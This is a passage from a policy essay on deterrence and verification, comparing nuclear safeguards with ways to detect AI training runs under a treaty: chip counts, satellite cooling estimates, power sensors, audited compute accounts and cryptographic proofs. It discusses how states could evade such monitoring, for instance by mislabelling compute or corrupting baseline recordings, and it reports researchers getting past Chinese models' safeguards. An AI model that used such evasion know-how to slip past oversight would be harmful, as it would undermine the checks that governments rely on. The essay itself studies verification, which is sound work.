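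The elaborate cover suggests that Soviet leaders, unlike the planners of the radar, did not want to be caught. It is weaker evidence of how likely they thought discovery was. The main danger was probably that someone who knew the secret would reveal it. The National Academies call human intelligence the surest way to find a hidden nuclear stockpile, and the same reasoning applies to a secret laboratory. Suppose each person who knows the secret has a 1 in 20,000 chance each year of revealing it to another government. Over ten years, a programme with 300 such people has a 14 per cent chance of exposure, while one with 10,000 has a chance above 99 per cent. A government can screen its staff but can never know that nobody has talked. The other side does not have to spend anything or bluff to create this uncertainty. The risk of a leak did not deter the Soviet programme, and about fifteen years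 passed before a leak exposed it.

### What the IAEA tells states now

Environmental sampling stopped being a surprise after the North Korea and Iraq cases. The IAEA adopted it as a standard tool in the mid-1990s, and anyone who might cheat at a declared enrichment plant now knows about it. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) quotes the physicist Marvin Miller, who calls it a significant deterrent there because a plant can hardly avoid releasing particles and the analysis is very precise. The IAEA lost little when the surprise was gone, since even an operator who knows about the particles has trouble cleaning them up.

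The agency is also open about its goals. Its standard agreement with member states aims at "timely detection" of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material and deterrence "by the risk of early detection". In 1977 technical advisers proposed numbers for the amount of material that matters, the time allowed for detection, the detection probability and the false alarm rate. These became the planning figures in the IAEA's glossary. The goals for timely detection are one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor, three months for such material in spent fuel, and one year for material that needs further enrichment.

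These numbers are targets, not measures of performance. Cochran, who worked for an American environmental group, wrote in 2005 that limited money and resistance from member states kept inspections less frequent than the goals implied. He also thought the goals were too lax. By the IAEA's own estimate, a well-prepared state could turn plutonium or uranium metal into bomb parts in seven to ten days, so an inspection a month later would come too late.

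Unannounced inspections can partly close this gap. Suppose a state needs ten days to make the parts, and any visit during those days would expose it. If inspectors come exactly every 30 days, the state can start as soon as they leave and be certain to finish. If they instead have a 1 in 30 chance of coming on any given day, they make the same number of visits on average, but the chance of at least one visit during the ten days is 29 per cent, above the 20 per cent needed to deter the state in the earlier examples. As in Avenhaus's model, inspectors can publish the odds if they keep the dates secret.

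Surprise is hard to achieve. The IAEA arranged for inspectors to enter the centrifuge halls at enrichment plants with an element of surprise, but the procedures also had to protect the operators' commercial secrets. After 1993 Iraq set up an organisation whose official purpose was to help the United Nations inspectors. Koch and colleagues report that Charles Duelfer, the inspectors' deputy leader, believed its real purpose was to track them and prevent surprise visits.

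Publishing the method also lets a state look for its weak points. At a plant that separates plutonium, inspectors compare the amount that should be there with the amount the operator declares, and the two never match exactly. Cochran argued that a state could hide a theft inside this discrepancy. The National Academies call it a common misperception that a state can safely take as much as the margin of error. Their reasoning implies that such a state would be caught about half the time. At a plant handling 800 kilograms of plutonium a year, a 1 per cent margin of error is 8 kilograms, which the IAEA counts as enough for a first bomb.

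The danger grows with the size of the plant. At a plant ten times larger, the margin would be 80 kilograms, and the theft of 8 kilograms would raise an alarm only about 4 per cent of the time, compared with about 2.5 per cent when nothing was stolen. Accounting alone could therefore deter theft from the small plant but probably not from the large one, where the IAEA has to rely on other checks.

None of these goals protects against a plant that inspectors do not know about. Miller estimated that centrifuges able to make about 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year might fit in 500 square metres and use less than 100 kilowatts of power, whereas a reactor able to make enough plutonium for ten bombs a year would give off as much heat as a small city, according to the National Academies. After Iraq and North Korea, the IAEA developed the Additional Protocol, an agreement that requires states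 to declare more and gives inspectors wider access. In 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, Blix's successor, reported that he could not verify Iran's claims unless it accepted the protocol. This public admission of weakness put pressure on Iran.

### Violations that never happened

All five cases are failures of deterrence, because a violation that a government decides against leaves nothing for inspectors to find. Koch and colleagues concede that critics may call their sample skewed for this reason, but reply that agreements nobody has ever violated are rare. But deterrence works on individual decisions, so a large treaty that one member violates may still have deterred many others that were tempted to cheat.

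A count of detected violations could mislead. Suppose a hundred governments are tempted to cheat. If monitoring is strong and they believe it is, only ten cheat and inspectors catch eight of them. If monitoring is weak, all hundred cheat and inspectors again catch eight. A historian would find eight violations in both cases, although there was ten times as much cheating in the second.

The selection also biases what the cases seem to show about governments' beliefs. Suppose inspectors would catch a violation 30 per cent of the time, and ten governments tempted to cheat estimate that chance at between 10 and 50 per cent, with an average of 30. If a government complies whenever its estimate is above 20 per cent, only those with the lowest estimates will cheat. Every violator will then have underrated the inspectors, even though the average estimate was correct. The mistakes of North Korea and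 Iran are therefore weak evidence that states in general underrate inspectors.

The evidence about what officials believed is also uneven. Much of the Soviet material on Krasnoyarsk comes from Katayev's files and the recollections of former officials, who had reason to attribute the violation to building costs rather than to preparations for a nationwide missile defence. Iraqi officials made their admissions to inspectors after a defeat, and no North Korean official has given an account like Rouhani's. South Africa cooperated far more fully when it opened its abandoned nuclear weapons programme to the IAEA in 1993, yet inspectors could account for its highly enriched uranium only to within about 25 kilograms. Such records can show how much material a state made, but to show that monitoring deterred a violation, a historian would need minutes in which officials dropped a plan because they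 feared the inspectors. A government that never cheated has little reason to release such minutes.

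## What can be detected of an AI training run

No treaty yet limits the training of AI models, so there are no violators' files to study, as there are for Iraq and the Soviet Union. Several groups have proposed such treaties, and researchers are working out how much of a violation an outside government could detect. A training run is the computation that produces a model, often using many thousands of chips for weeks. Running the finished model to answer questions is called inference. The same chips in the same building can do both, so AI is harder to monitor than missile silos, which have only one use.

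An outside government might want to find an undeclared data centre, learn what a known one is doing, or add up the computing that a country or company spreads over many sites. A method that does one of these well can be of little use for the others.

### Counting chips

A model is a file that anyone with access can copy, but training one takes scarce hardware. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, argues that outsiders could now or soon check the amount of computing power and how it is allocated, partly because computing power is measurable and only a few companies have enough of it.

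The research group Epoch AI uses customs records and domestic production figures to estimate where the world's AI chips are, in a database linked from its *Geopolitics of AI*. It also estimates the future output of Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, from the company's supply of high-bandwidth memory, a component that advanced AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory in 2028 as its entire domestic supply, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. An upper limit like this holds even if a lot of smuggling goes unnoticed.

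But a national total does not show where the chips are. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026. If that estimate were 5 per cent too low, it would miss about 45,000 chips, enough for a substantial data centre. The IAEA has the same difficulty with small percentage errors at large plutonium plants.

The total also does not show how the chips are being used. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses its computing power without something like a "Know Your Customer" scheme, which would require sellers to identify their buyers.

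### The Horinger data centre

The most detailed public attempt to measure a foreign AI site is *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, November 2026), a study of Huawei's campus at Horinger, Inner Mongolia. The commercial satellite images that Cottier and Bye bought for Epoch AI show that developers demolished villages to make room for three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings.

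Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so cooling equipment indicates how much power a building's computers can draw. Cottier and Bye estimated this for each building from the type, size and number of its cooling units. The North zone had far fewer cooling towers than the other two, and one of its buildings had no visible cooling at all. Modern AI servers are often more than ten times as power-dense as the industry average, so they concluded that the North zone probably held no powerful AI chips. Four apparently finished buildings in the other zones had dense cooling equipment, which suggested capacity for 286 megawatts of computing.

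They then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image showed what seemed to be water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, several fans had coloured "ghosts" because the satellite records different colours at slightly different moments and the blades move in between. Three of the four buildings showed such signs. The fourth showed none, which fits a public disclosure implying that it was complete but not yet operating in September. This match slightly supports the method.

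Images do not show how full a building is, so Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a page the group updates as it gets new images, uses the area's reported occupancy rate of about 76 per cent. This lowers the estimate for the four buildings from 286 megawatts to about 216, and gives 170 megawatts for the three that were running in August.

No image showed a chip, so Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled each building at Horinger with the chips it had been selling about four months earlier. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs in operation. Analysts compare sites in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. Cottier and Bye put a 910C at about 0.76 of an H100 and the whole site at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest AI data centre in the world,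 has about 14 times that capacity.

If the figure for Colossus 2 is right, the interval puts Horinger at between 3 and 12 per cent of it. That is precise enough for the study's purpose, because Horinger is far behind anywhere in that range. Verifying a treaty might require more precision. If a treaty capped every site at 100,000 H100-equivalents, the best estimate would put Horinger well under the cap, but the interval extends to 41 per cent over it. A government with only this evidence could not tell whether Huawei was complying.

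Converting megawatts to H100-equivalents also requires knowing which chips are inside. Huawei's documents support the assumption that the chips are Huawei's. If the owner had installed more efficient chips from another supplier, the roofs and fans would look the same and the estimate would be too low.

Cottier and Bye do not say whether anyone trained a model at Horinger. Huawei's documents mention servers designed mainly for both training and running large models. The difference would matter a great deal to a treaty that banned, say, training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI puts the site's peak speed at 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations a second. If chips in training reach a third of their peak speed, the site could complete a banned run in about 22 days. Epoch AI's timeline has no entry for nearly nine months, between 11 June 2025 and 5 March 2026. A government with its own satellites would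 look far more often, but a photograph taken during a banned run would probably look much like one taken while the chips were running a model for customers.

### Known sites and unknown ones

Epoch AI did not have to search for the Horinger site. Its timeline begins in October 2023, when developers started clearing land after an official ceremony, and a local government announcement helped the group estimate when the fourth building would open. The study therefore tests how well outsiders can follow a known site, and it is little evidence that they would find a hidden one. American intelligence was slow to find even the huge radar at Krasnoyarsk.

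The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, written by a trained imagery analyst, suggests that satellites are unlikely to find data centres whose locations are unknown. Even the largest may look too much like other industrial buildings, and smaller ones can sit inside existing offices or factories. The paper suggests that satellites work best for following construction at known sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. Once construction ends, little changes on the outside.

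The images have been most useful for checking companies' claims about construction. In April 2025 Khazna, which was building a large data centre at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. Images from less than three weeks earlier showed that builders had not finished laying the foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", so the overstatement does not prove that it was bluffing.

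At Colossus, an older site in Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones, and a satellite image from that October showed 12. Gas turbines stand in the open, so anyone who can get a picture can count them, but the rules that matter most for AI would cover what happens indoors.

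Colossus also provides one of the few checks on the cooling method. The site's published capacity of 300 megawatts fell within Epoch AI's estimated range, but that range was wide, from about 200 to 500 megawatts. Analysts can count cooling towers without knowing how fast the fans turn, and some Amazon designs may have no clear cooling equipment to count.

Thermal cameras might help monitor operating sites because they record heat directly. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can distinguish features about 3.5 metres across. The Federation of American Scientists lists its use on data centres as a subject for future research.

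### People who talk

A leak or a spy can reveal things a satellite cannot, such as which model a company trained and on what hardware. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a leaked transcript of remarks by Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. He discussed the company's computing infrastructure, how it trains and deploys models, and how good Huawei's AI systems are. Cottier and Bye's images alone could not have shown most of this.

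Even an insider's account needs checking. Tech Buzz China compared Liang's technical claims with public disclosures, technical papers and supply-chain data. It also examined whether Meituan, another Chinese company, could plausibly have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, as Meituan claimed. Companies have reason to exaggerate what they achieve with domestic hardware, and leaked accounts can include those exaggerations.

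Intelligence agencies presumably have better sources, but they publish no detection rates. ChinaTalk's analysts "hope" that the American government has a credible secret estimate of China's computing power. If American policy specialists do not know how much their government can detect, Beijing may not know either, although its spies may give it information the specialists lack.

### Adding up the work

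One way to measure a country's computing is to estimate each site and add the results. Some of the errors cancel. If twenty sites of equal size each had an independent error of about 50 per cent, the error in the total would be only about 11 per cent. But Epoch AI uses the same cooling model and similar assumptions about chip sales for many sites. An error in one of those assumptions would push many of the estimates in the same direction, and adding more sites would not reduce it. The total also leaves out any site that nobody has found.

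The alternative is for companies to keep accounts of how they use their computing power and let someone audit them. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost any limit on AI development short of switching off the chips needs such accounts, because a company could otherwise obey the limit on the computing that others monitor and break it on the rest.

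*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how the accounts would work. A company would log every job on its chips, recording the chip-hours used, who ran it, and details such as the model and data involved. People and AI systems would sort the jobs, chiefly by whether they help make models more capable. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In an invented example, 64 per cent of a company's computing goes to research that improves capabilities and 19 per cent to serving customers. The rest includes other research, safety filters and idle chips.

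Dean and Larsen suggest that each disclosure describe perhaps 30 of the projects that the company counts as unrelated to capabilities, chosen at random with probability proportional to their computing. If 10 per cent of the computing in that category was really capabilities work, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project about 96 per cent of the time. If only 2 per cent was mislabelled, the chance would be about 45 per cent. These are good odds for deterrence, but somebody still has to recognise the mislabelled project from its description. Dean and Larsen admit that capabilities work is hard to define crisply and that there are many edge cases, so an auditor could face the kind of dispute that Washington and Moscow had over "rapid" reloading.

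They think their basic scheme is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional measures could hold the error to about 6 per cent even then. They reached this figure by argument and not through a trial audit, so it is not a measured value like the test ban network's detection limit. It assumes that the logging covers all of a company's computing, the sorting is sound and a capable auditor has access.

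Taken at face value, an error of 6 per cent would be small enough for some purposes. Dean and Larsen illustrate a slowdown in which capabilities work falls from 66 to 20 per cent of a company's computing. If the error is 6 per cent of all the company's computing, those two levels would be easy to tell apart. But they also discuss a cap of 15 per cent. A company that reported exactly 15 per cent could then be using 21, which is 40 per cent more than the cap allows, and an honest company could appear to exceed the cap by the same margin.

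Some risks remain even with an auditor. Executives might lie, staff might conspire without their leaders' knowledge, and a company might drift into favourable classifications without anyone deciding to deceive. Dean and Larsen recommend publishing the accounts where a false statement carries legal liability, as it does in financial reports. They expect chief executives to check their figures carefully if they could be punished for getting them wrong. That might work on a company in a country with strong courts, but it would do much less about a government that wanted its companies to cheat. On their blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) add that they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

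### Checking what the chips computed

The most precise methods measure the chips themselves. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) wrapped a sensing coil around a chip's power supply and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, training or doing inference. Kimpson then fitted a statistical model to the permitted work only, so that it would flag anything unusual without needing examples of forbidden work.

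The model flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows that contained forbidden training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. When he ran it as a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. These are the best measured error rates of any method here. Given the 188 detections without a miss, the true detection rate in the same conditions is very probably above 98 per cent.

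The false alarm rate is much less certain, because it comes from a single alarm. The rate could plausibly be from one every hour and a half to one every two weeks. At one every 8.8 hours, a site with 100,000 chips and a sensor on each would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. An inspector could choose to respond only when many chips raised an alarm together. That makes sense for a large training run, but it would need testing on a large cluster.

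The monitor also needs an honest recording of permitted work to compare against. An incomplete recording causes constant alarms, which the inspector will notice, but a corrupt one can cause the system to miss hidden training. An inspector who trusts such a system would be as overconfident as the officials in the earlier example who kept finding nothing with poor sensors. Kimpson points out that sensors like this can read the signal without the operator's cooperation. Inspectors would still need permission to install them in a foreign data centre.

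*Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, describes FlashProve, a prototype that lets a company commit to a particular model and then prove cryptographically that each answer came from it. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help check compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. Such a proof shows that a declared computation took place as described, but it does not rule out other computations on other chips.

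*Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) distinguishes two goals for verification tools. They could confirm that a data centre is running only permitted models, which would support a complete pause on training, or that training stays within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of operations. Lui considers the second goal arguably more demanding, but it would let some training continue. She warns against pursuing only the first.

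### Which tools are ready

More than 100 researchers and engineers met in California in May 2026 to compare methods, and *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) summarises the state of each. Confidential computing, in which a chip certifies what code it is running, already exists in commercial hardware. It requires trust in the chip's maker, offers limited protection against someone who can tamper with the hardware, and is generally unsuitable for training or running the largest models. Cryptographic proofs used to take many orders of magnitude longer than the computation they checked, but researchers have been narrowing the gap. Recomputation, running the same inputs again and comparing the outputs, is still at the prototype stage, partly because identical inputs do not always give identical outputs.

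The workshop also found that the crudeness of power sensors is an advantage. They reveal little about a company's secrets, so a government might accept them where it would refuse closer inspection. Coe and Vaynman identified the same trade-off in arms treaties.

| Method | What it can help with | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and production estimates | A ceiling on a country's computing | In use |
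| Satellite images and cooling estimates | Size and construction of large known sites | In use, with wide error ranges |
| Leaks and spies | Potentially anything, but unpredictably | In use, with no published detection rate |
| Audited compute accounts | Adding up a company's work | Proposed |
| Power sensors on chips | Spotting training at a known site | Small experiments |
| Cryptographic proofs and recomputation | Confirming declared inference | Prototypes |
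| Proofs about training itself | Enforcing a limit on training runs | Early research |

In a later survey, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and other Chinese and Western researchers (2026) also write that the mechanisms they discuss vary in maturity and need further research and testing. The field is also small. The first workshop on verifying AI treaties drew about 40 people, according to nacicankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*.

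David (in Somerville) (2026), a blogger who says he is not an expert, writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, and the new tools would allow the data centres to reopen. The Horinger images fit this view, since they could not distinguish training from inference but did show cooling fans turning. An outside government could therefore check a shutdown at a large known site far more easily than a rule about what its chips may compute.

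## Arguments about claiming to monitor AI training

Governments already make public claims about how foreign companies trained their AI models, usually without showing much evidence. The claims so far concern export controls and intellectual property, but they give some idea of how officials would talk about monitoring under a treaty that limited training.

### What Washington says it knows

In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced, which American export controls bar from China. The official thought the chips were probably at DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia but declined to say how the government knew, according to Deccan Herald's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*.

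Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) had already relayed a press report, based on unnamed sources, that smugglers had brought Blackwell chips into China after installing them in data centres in other countries. Outsiders could not tell whether the official had separate intelligence or was relying on the same sources. The refusal to explain may have been strategic ambiguity, meant to keep DeepSeek unsure what Washington could see, or it may simply have been meant to protect a source.

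The official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove the technical traces of American chips. This made the claim hard to refute, because finding no traces would only have confirmed the prediction. It also let DeepSeek know that somebody might look. According to The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say*, the official expected DeepSeek to claim publicly that it had used Huawei's chips. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes that DeepSeek's technical report on the model, V4, did not name the training chips, although its report on the earlier V3 had. The omission fits the American account, but DeepSeek, caught between two governments, might have kept quiet anyway.

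In April 2025, University of Virginia researchers wrote in NSDPI's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) that they had found no technical evidence that DeepSeek had evaded export controls. They warned that it was hard to infer the hardware used from a claimed result. By November 2026, Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) was reporting that researchers had found "fingerprints" of Blackwell chips in Chinese models. If their method is sound, outsiders can now test a kind of claim that they had to take on trust in February.

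### The distillation advisory

The US government has made more detailed claims about distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, wrote in a memo that the government "has information indicating" deliberate, industrial-scale distillation campaigns, mainly from China. The Chinese embassy called this pure slander, according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns*. On 8 September the NSA, CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory on distillation that named six Chinese firms and listed American models the firms had allegedly used.

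China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless. In the state-run Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Chen and Li (2026) complained that the agencies had provided no evidence. That is too harsh, because the agencies did describe how the firms disguised their requests. But they mostly asserted which firm had used which model, without the data a reader would need to check.

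The agencies state that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. This cannot be right as written, because OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. R1 had already come out in January 2025. The agencies may have confused the original models with later versions, and the error does little to weaken their main charge. But anyone who checks the release dates can find it, and it gives Beijing an easy reason to dismiss the rest.

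The evidence for the main charge is good because the requests arrive at American companies' own servers. In February Anthropic said that three Chinese laboratories had set up more than 24,000 fake accounts and held over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, according to Just Security. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, told the Senate that there was strong evidence of distillation. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* adds evidence from China, describing how a team led by academics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences got past the safeguards of several Chinese models. One then identified itself as Claude, and another answered that OpenAI had created it. A model can pick up such answers from text on the web, so this is weaker evidence than the server records.

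Server records show what a company asked for, but not how much the answers improved its models or whether Washington could detect a secret training run that never contacted an American server. The agencies go well beyond such records when they call distillation the "core" of these firms' strategy. Lawfare quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who doubted that distillation could explain the performance of Kimi K3, a model from one of the six firms. His doubt carries some weight because OpenAI had itself complained of distillation.

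The agencies signaled that they were less sure of Beijing's role than of the rest of the accusation. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, they wrote only that the campaigns had "likely" gone on with the Chinese government's awareness.

The agencies also advised American companies to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation. The Next Web objects that every false alarm would leave an ordinary customer with worse answers and no way to know. Because the advice is public, both distillers and honest customers now have reason to doubt the answers they receive, even if no company has altered any. This effect works like strategic ambiguity, though there is no evidence that the agencies planned it.

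Claiming to have detected a violation deters little if nobody acts on the claim. In the December 2026 CBS News report *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*, a source said that chip-smuggling cases had "died inside Commerce", the department that enforces the export controls. The department's investigators turned to the FBI. If the insiders are right, smugglers had less to fear from discovery than Washington's statements implied.

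### How long a secret run takes

Advocates of a treaty make confident claims too. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors working alongside a company's staff could make unapproved training "extremely difficult" to hide, and compares hiding it to getting a plane off a runway without air traffic control noticing. The comparison is fair for data centres that inspectors can enter, but much less so for ones they don't know exist. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* says that verification technologies can let both countries pace AI development without naively trusting each other. That may become true, but most of the tools are still prototypes.

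In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach the designers of AI agreements, Daley (2026) argues that opponents have the political advantage if they can describe every hypothetical evasion as proof that the whole agreement is unverifiable. He expects some objections to expose real defects and others to be attempts to kill the agreement, presented as engineering requirements.

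The chance of catching a secret training run depends heavily on how long the run takes. Suppose that satellites, customs records and spies together give a 5 per cent chance of noticing it in any one week. The chance of catching a 12-week run is then 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 per cent, and the chance of catching a 4-week run is 19 per cent. The state in the earlier examples complies if it expects a detection probability above 20 per cent, so it would not risk the 12-week run but would just be willing to try the 4-week one.

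An honest claim about detection can go out of date. If engineers learn to finish a training run in four weeks instead of twelve on the same chips, a government that truthfully claimed a 46 per cent chance of detecting the run now has a 19 per cent chance. Using three times as many chips would also shorten the run, but would make it easier to notice. Missile silos changed far more slowly, so an honest estimate of how well satellites could count them stayed roughly right for years.

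Monitors also have to discover a run before it ends, because the owner of a finished model can copy the file and hide the copies anywhere. Daley writes that a regime that finds a run only after this point "provides information, not a warning". If it takes four weeks to confirm a suspicion and get the run stopped, monitors must detect a 12-week run within its first eight weeks, and the chance of stopping it falls from 46 to 34 per cent. The 4-week run would be over before anyone could act. American intelligence was slow to find the Krasnoyarsk radar, but the radar was still unfinished and, unlike a model, could not be copied and hidden elsewhere.

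The gain from cheating may also be much larger than in the earlier examples, because a government might believe that the first country with a sufficiently powerful model would keep its lead for good. If g, the gain from an undetected violation, is 20 instead of 2, and c, the loss from being caught, is still 8, the deterrence threshold is 20/28, or 71 per cent. A 5 per cent weekly chance of discovery adds up to only 46 per cent over a 12-week run. Reaching 71 per cent would require a weekly chance of about 10 per cent for a 12-week run and about 27 per cent for a 4-week run.

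Daley thinks the leader in such a race would have no incentive to accept monitoring. He therefore considers a more modest bargain, in which the United States and China would each declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let the other monitor it. Both could keep developing AI, but neither could easily surprise the other. This plausibly lowers g, since a state that is allowed to train openly has less to gain from training in secret.

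### The case for leaving rivals guessing

None of these writers openly argues that a government should bluff about its ability to monitor AI training. Mahnken came closest, but he was writing about weapons. Their silence is only weak evidence that nobody favours bluffing, because an official who recommended a bluff in public would spoil it. The case for bluffing has to be put together from arguments about related questions.

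The argument starts from the 71 per cent threshold. A government with a 5 per cent chance of detecting a training run each week needs its rival to believe the chance is 10 per cent. The rival would find the difference hard to measure. If it thinks the two figures equally likely and completes a 12-week run undetected, it should put the chance that the claim was a bluff at only about 66 per cent. This is because such a run would go undetected 54 per cent of the time if the true weekly figure were 5 per cent, and 28 per cent of the time if it were 10. Probing is therefore a poor way to expose an overstatement, although with stakes this high a rival may need only one undetected run.

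The claim would also be plausible, since intelligence agencies have sources that outsiders can't assess. An unhappy engineer could tell a foreign government about a secret training run, and neither Beijing nor Washington can rule this out. A government that says only that it has a number of ways to find out, as Pentagon officials suggested in 1972, gets some of the deterrent effect without lying.

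The argument from timing is more persuasive. Power sensors and cryptographic proofs are not ready, and by Gan's reasoning a pause gets harder to monitor the longer it lasts. If governments wait until they can honestly promise good detection, there may be little left to limit. On this view, people only have to believe an overstatement until engineers build a system that makes it true. The audit letters in Uruguay raised tax payments for about a year regardless of the odds they quoted, so a vague or inflated warning might gain at least some time. But the real system still needs funding, and the officials who control the budget may be among those who believe it already works.

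Keeping detection methods secret is easier to defend than overstating what they can detect. If researchers publish which traces a chip leaves in a model, companies can erase them. Daley wants the remaining uncertainty made public but also warns against publishing an "evasion manual".

### The case for candour

A bluff about monitoring AI training would face more outside scrutiny than one about Cold War satellites. In 1972 very few people outside the American and Soviet governments were able to judge what a reconnaissance satellite could detect. Today Epoch AI buys satellite images of Chinese data centres and publishes its estimates with their error ranges. If Washington claimed that it could tell from orbit whether a building was training a model or answering customers' questions, those researchers could explain why this was unlikely, but they could not refute a claim based on a spy's reports.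 A government would therefore take the least risk by exaggerating its human sources and the most by exaggerating its satellites, though being caught exaggerating either would make its claims about the other less credible.

Daley does not discuss bluffing, but his work offers another argument against overstating monitoring ability. The data that would show whether a training run stayed under a limit could also show how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. A country that fears this will restrict the data, which leaves its rival more uncertain. Politicians in the rival country then demand more access, and the fear of spying grows. Better AI makes the problem worse, because analysts can infer more from the same records, including those stored years earlier. In Daley's view, a stronger monitor can therefore make an agreement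 harder to reach. A monitor that only seems stronger would have the same effect. If Washington falsely claimed that its analysts could reconstruct a laboratory's research plan from its power readings, and Beijing believed it, Beijing would refuse to share the readings.

Daley wants monitoring systems that separate information about compliance from everything else and let the inspected side check what the systems collect. He calls this "filterability" and admits that nobody knows whether it would work against a determined state. He also proposes testing how a cheater might evade the monitoring, using scenarios that both sides agree on beforehand, with disclosed funding and independent replication. A panel that both sides trust would handle the sensitive tests, keep the methods secret, and publish its conclusions with uncertainty ranges. He wants to make it harder for opponents to manufacture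 a new engineering controversy whenever an agreement is close.

Suppose such a panel reported that the chance of noticing a secret run was between 3 and 8 per cent a week, or 31 to 63 per cent over 12 weeks. A state with a threshold of 20 per cent would comply anywhere in that range, so publishing it would not weaken deterrence. A state with a threshold of 50 per cent could not be sure whether the chance of detection was high enough to deter it, and the behaviour of the students in Jerusalem suggests that this kind of doubt makes people cautious. But a state with a threshold of 71 per cent would learn that it could probably get away with cheating.

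That last case is the main difficulty for candour. Its defenders can answer that both governments would learn from an honest estimate that they need a different bargain. The governments could raise the cost of discovery. With c at 24 instead of 8, the threshold falls to 45 per cent, which a true 46 per cent would just meet. Or they could choose a rule that is easier to check, such as Daley's advance declarations or a shutdown of large known sites. A government that had bluffed instead would have no reason to look for these alternatives, and its legislature would not know they were needed.

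Joint testing would leave both sides less room to bluff. Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades testing ideas that later went into the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban. He thinks there won't be that much time with AI and suggests short cycles of tests, perhaps starting unofficially. In their paper on precedents for cooperation between the United States and China, Shih and colleagues also call for research that both countries trust. They discuss how to turn broad safety goals into "concrete, checkable claims", which governments could verify through oversight, proofs or the infrastructure itself. Such claims are hard to inflate because the other side's engineers can test them. They could test whether a country can detect training on a particular type of chip within a day, for example, whereas "We can detect dangerous AI projects" could mean almost anything.

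A country with less at stake could also make the claims. Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* proposes Australia, which has no frontier laboratories to favour and no rival programme that could benefit from stolen secrets. It concedes that Beijing would not see an American ally as neutral, and suggests that Australia contribute to a multilateral body instead of acting alone. Robert Floyd's careful statements about the alleged Chinese nuclear test are a good example of what such a body could offer.

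### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, describe a kind of deterrence that needs no treaty. They expect that if one state raced to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, its rivals would be frightened enough to sabotage the project. The rivals might start with covert cyberattacks and could go as far as bombing data centres. The threat of sabotage would deter each state from trying. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

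The threat of sabotage works only if a state believes that its rivals would notice its dash for AI dominance in time, so a rival with poor intelligence has an unusually strong motive to pretend otherwise. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not recommend such bluffing. They favour more transparency, including inspections by AI systems that would reveal little beyond what they are checking, partly because false alarms could lead to needless sabotage.

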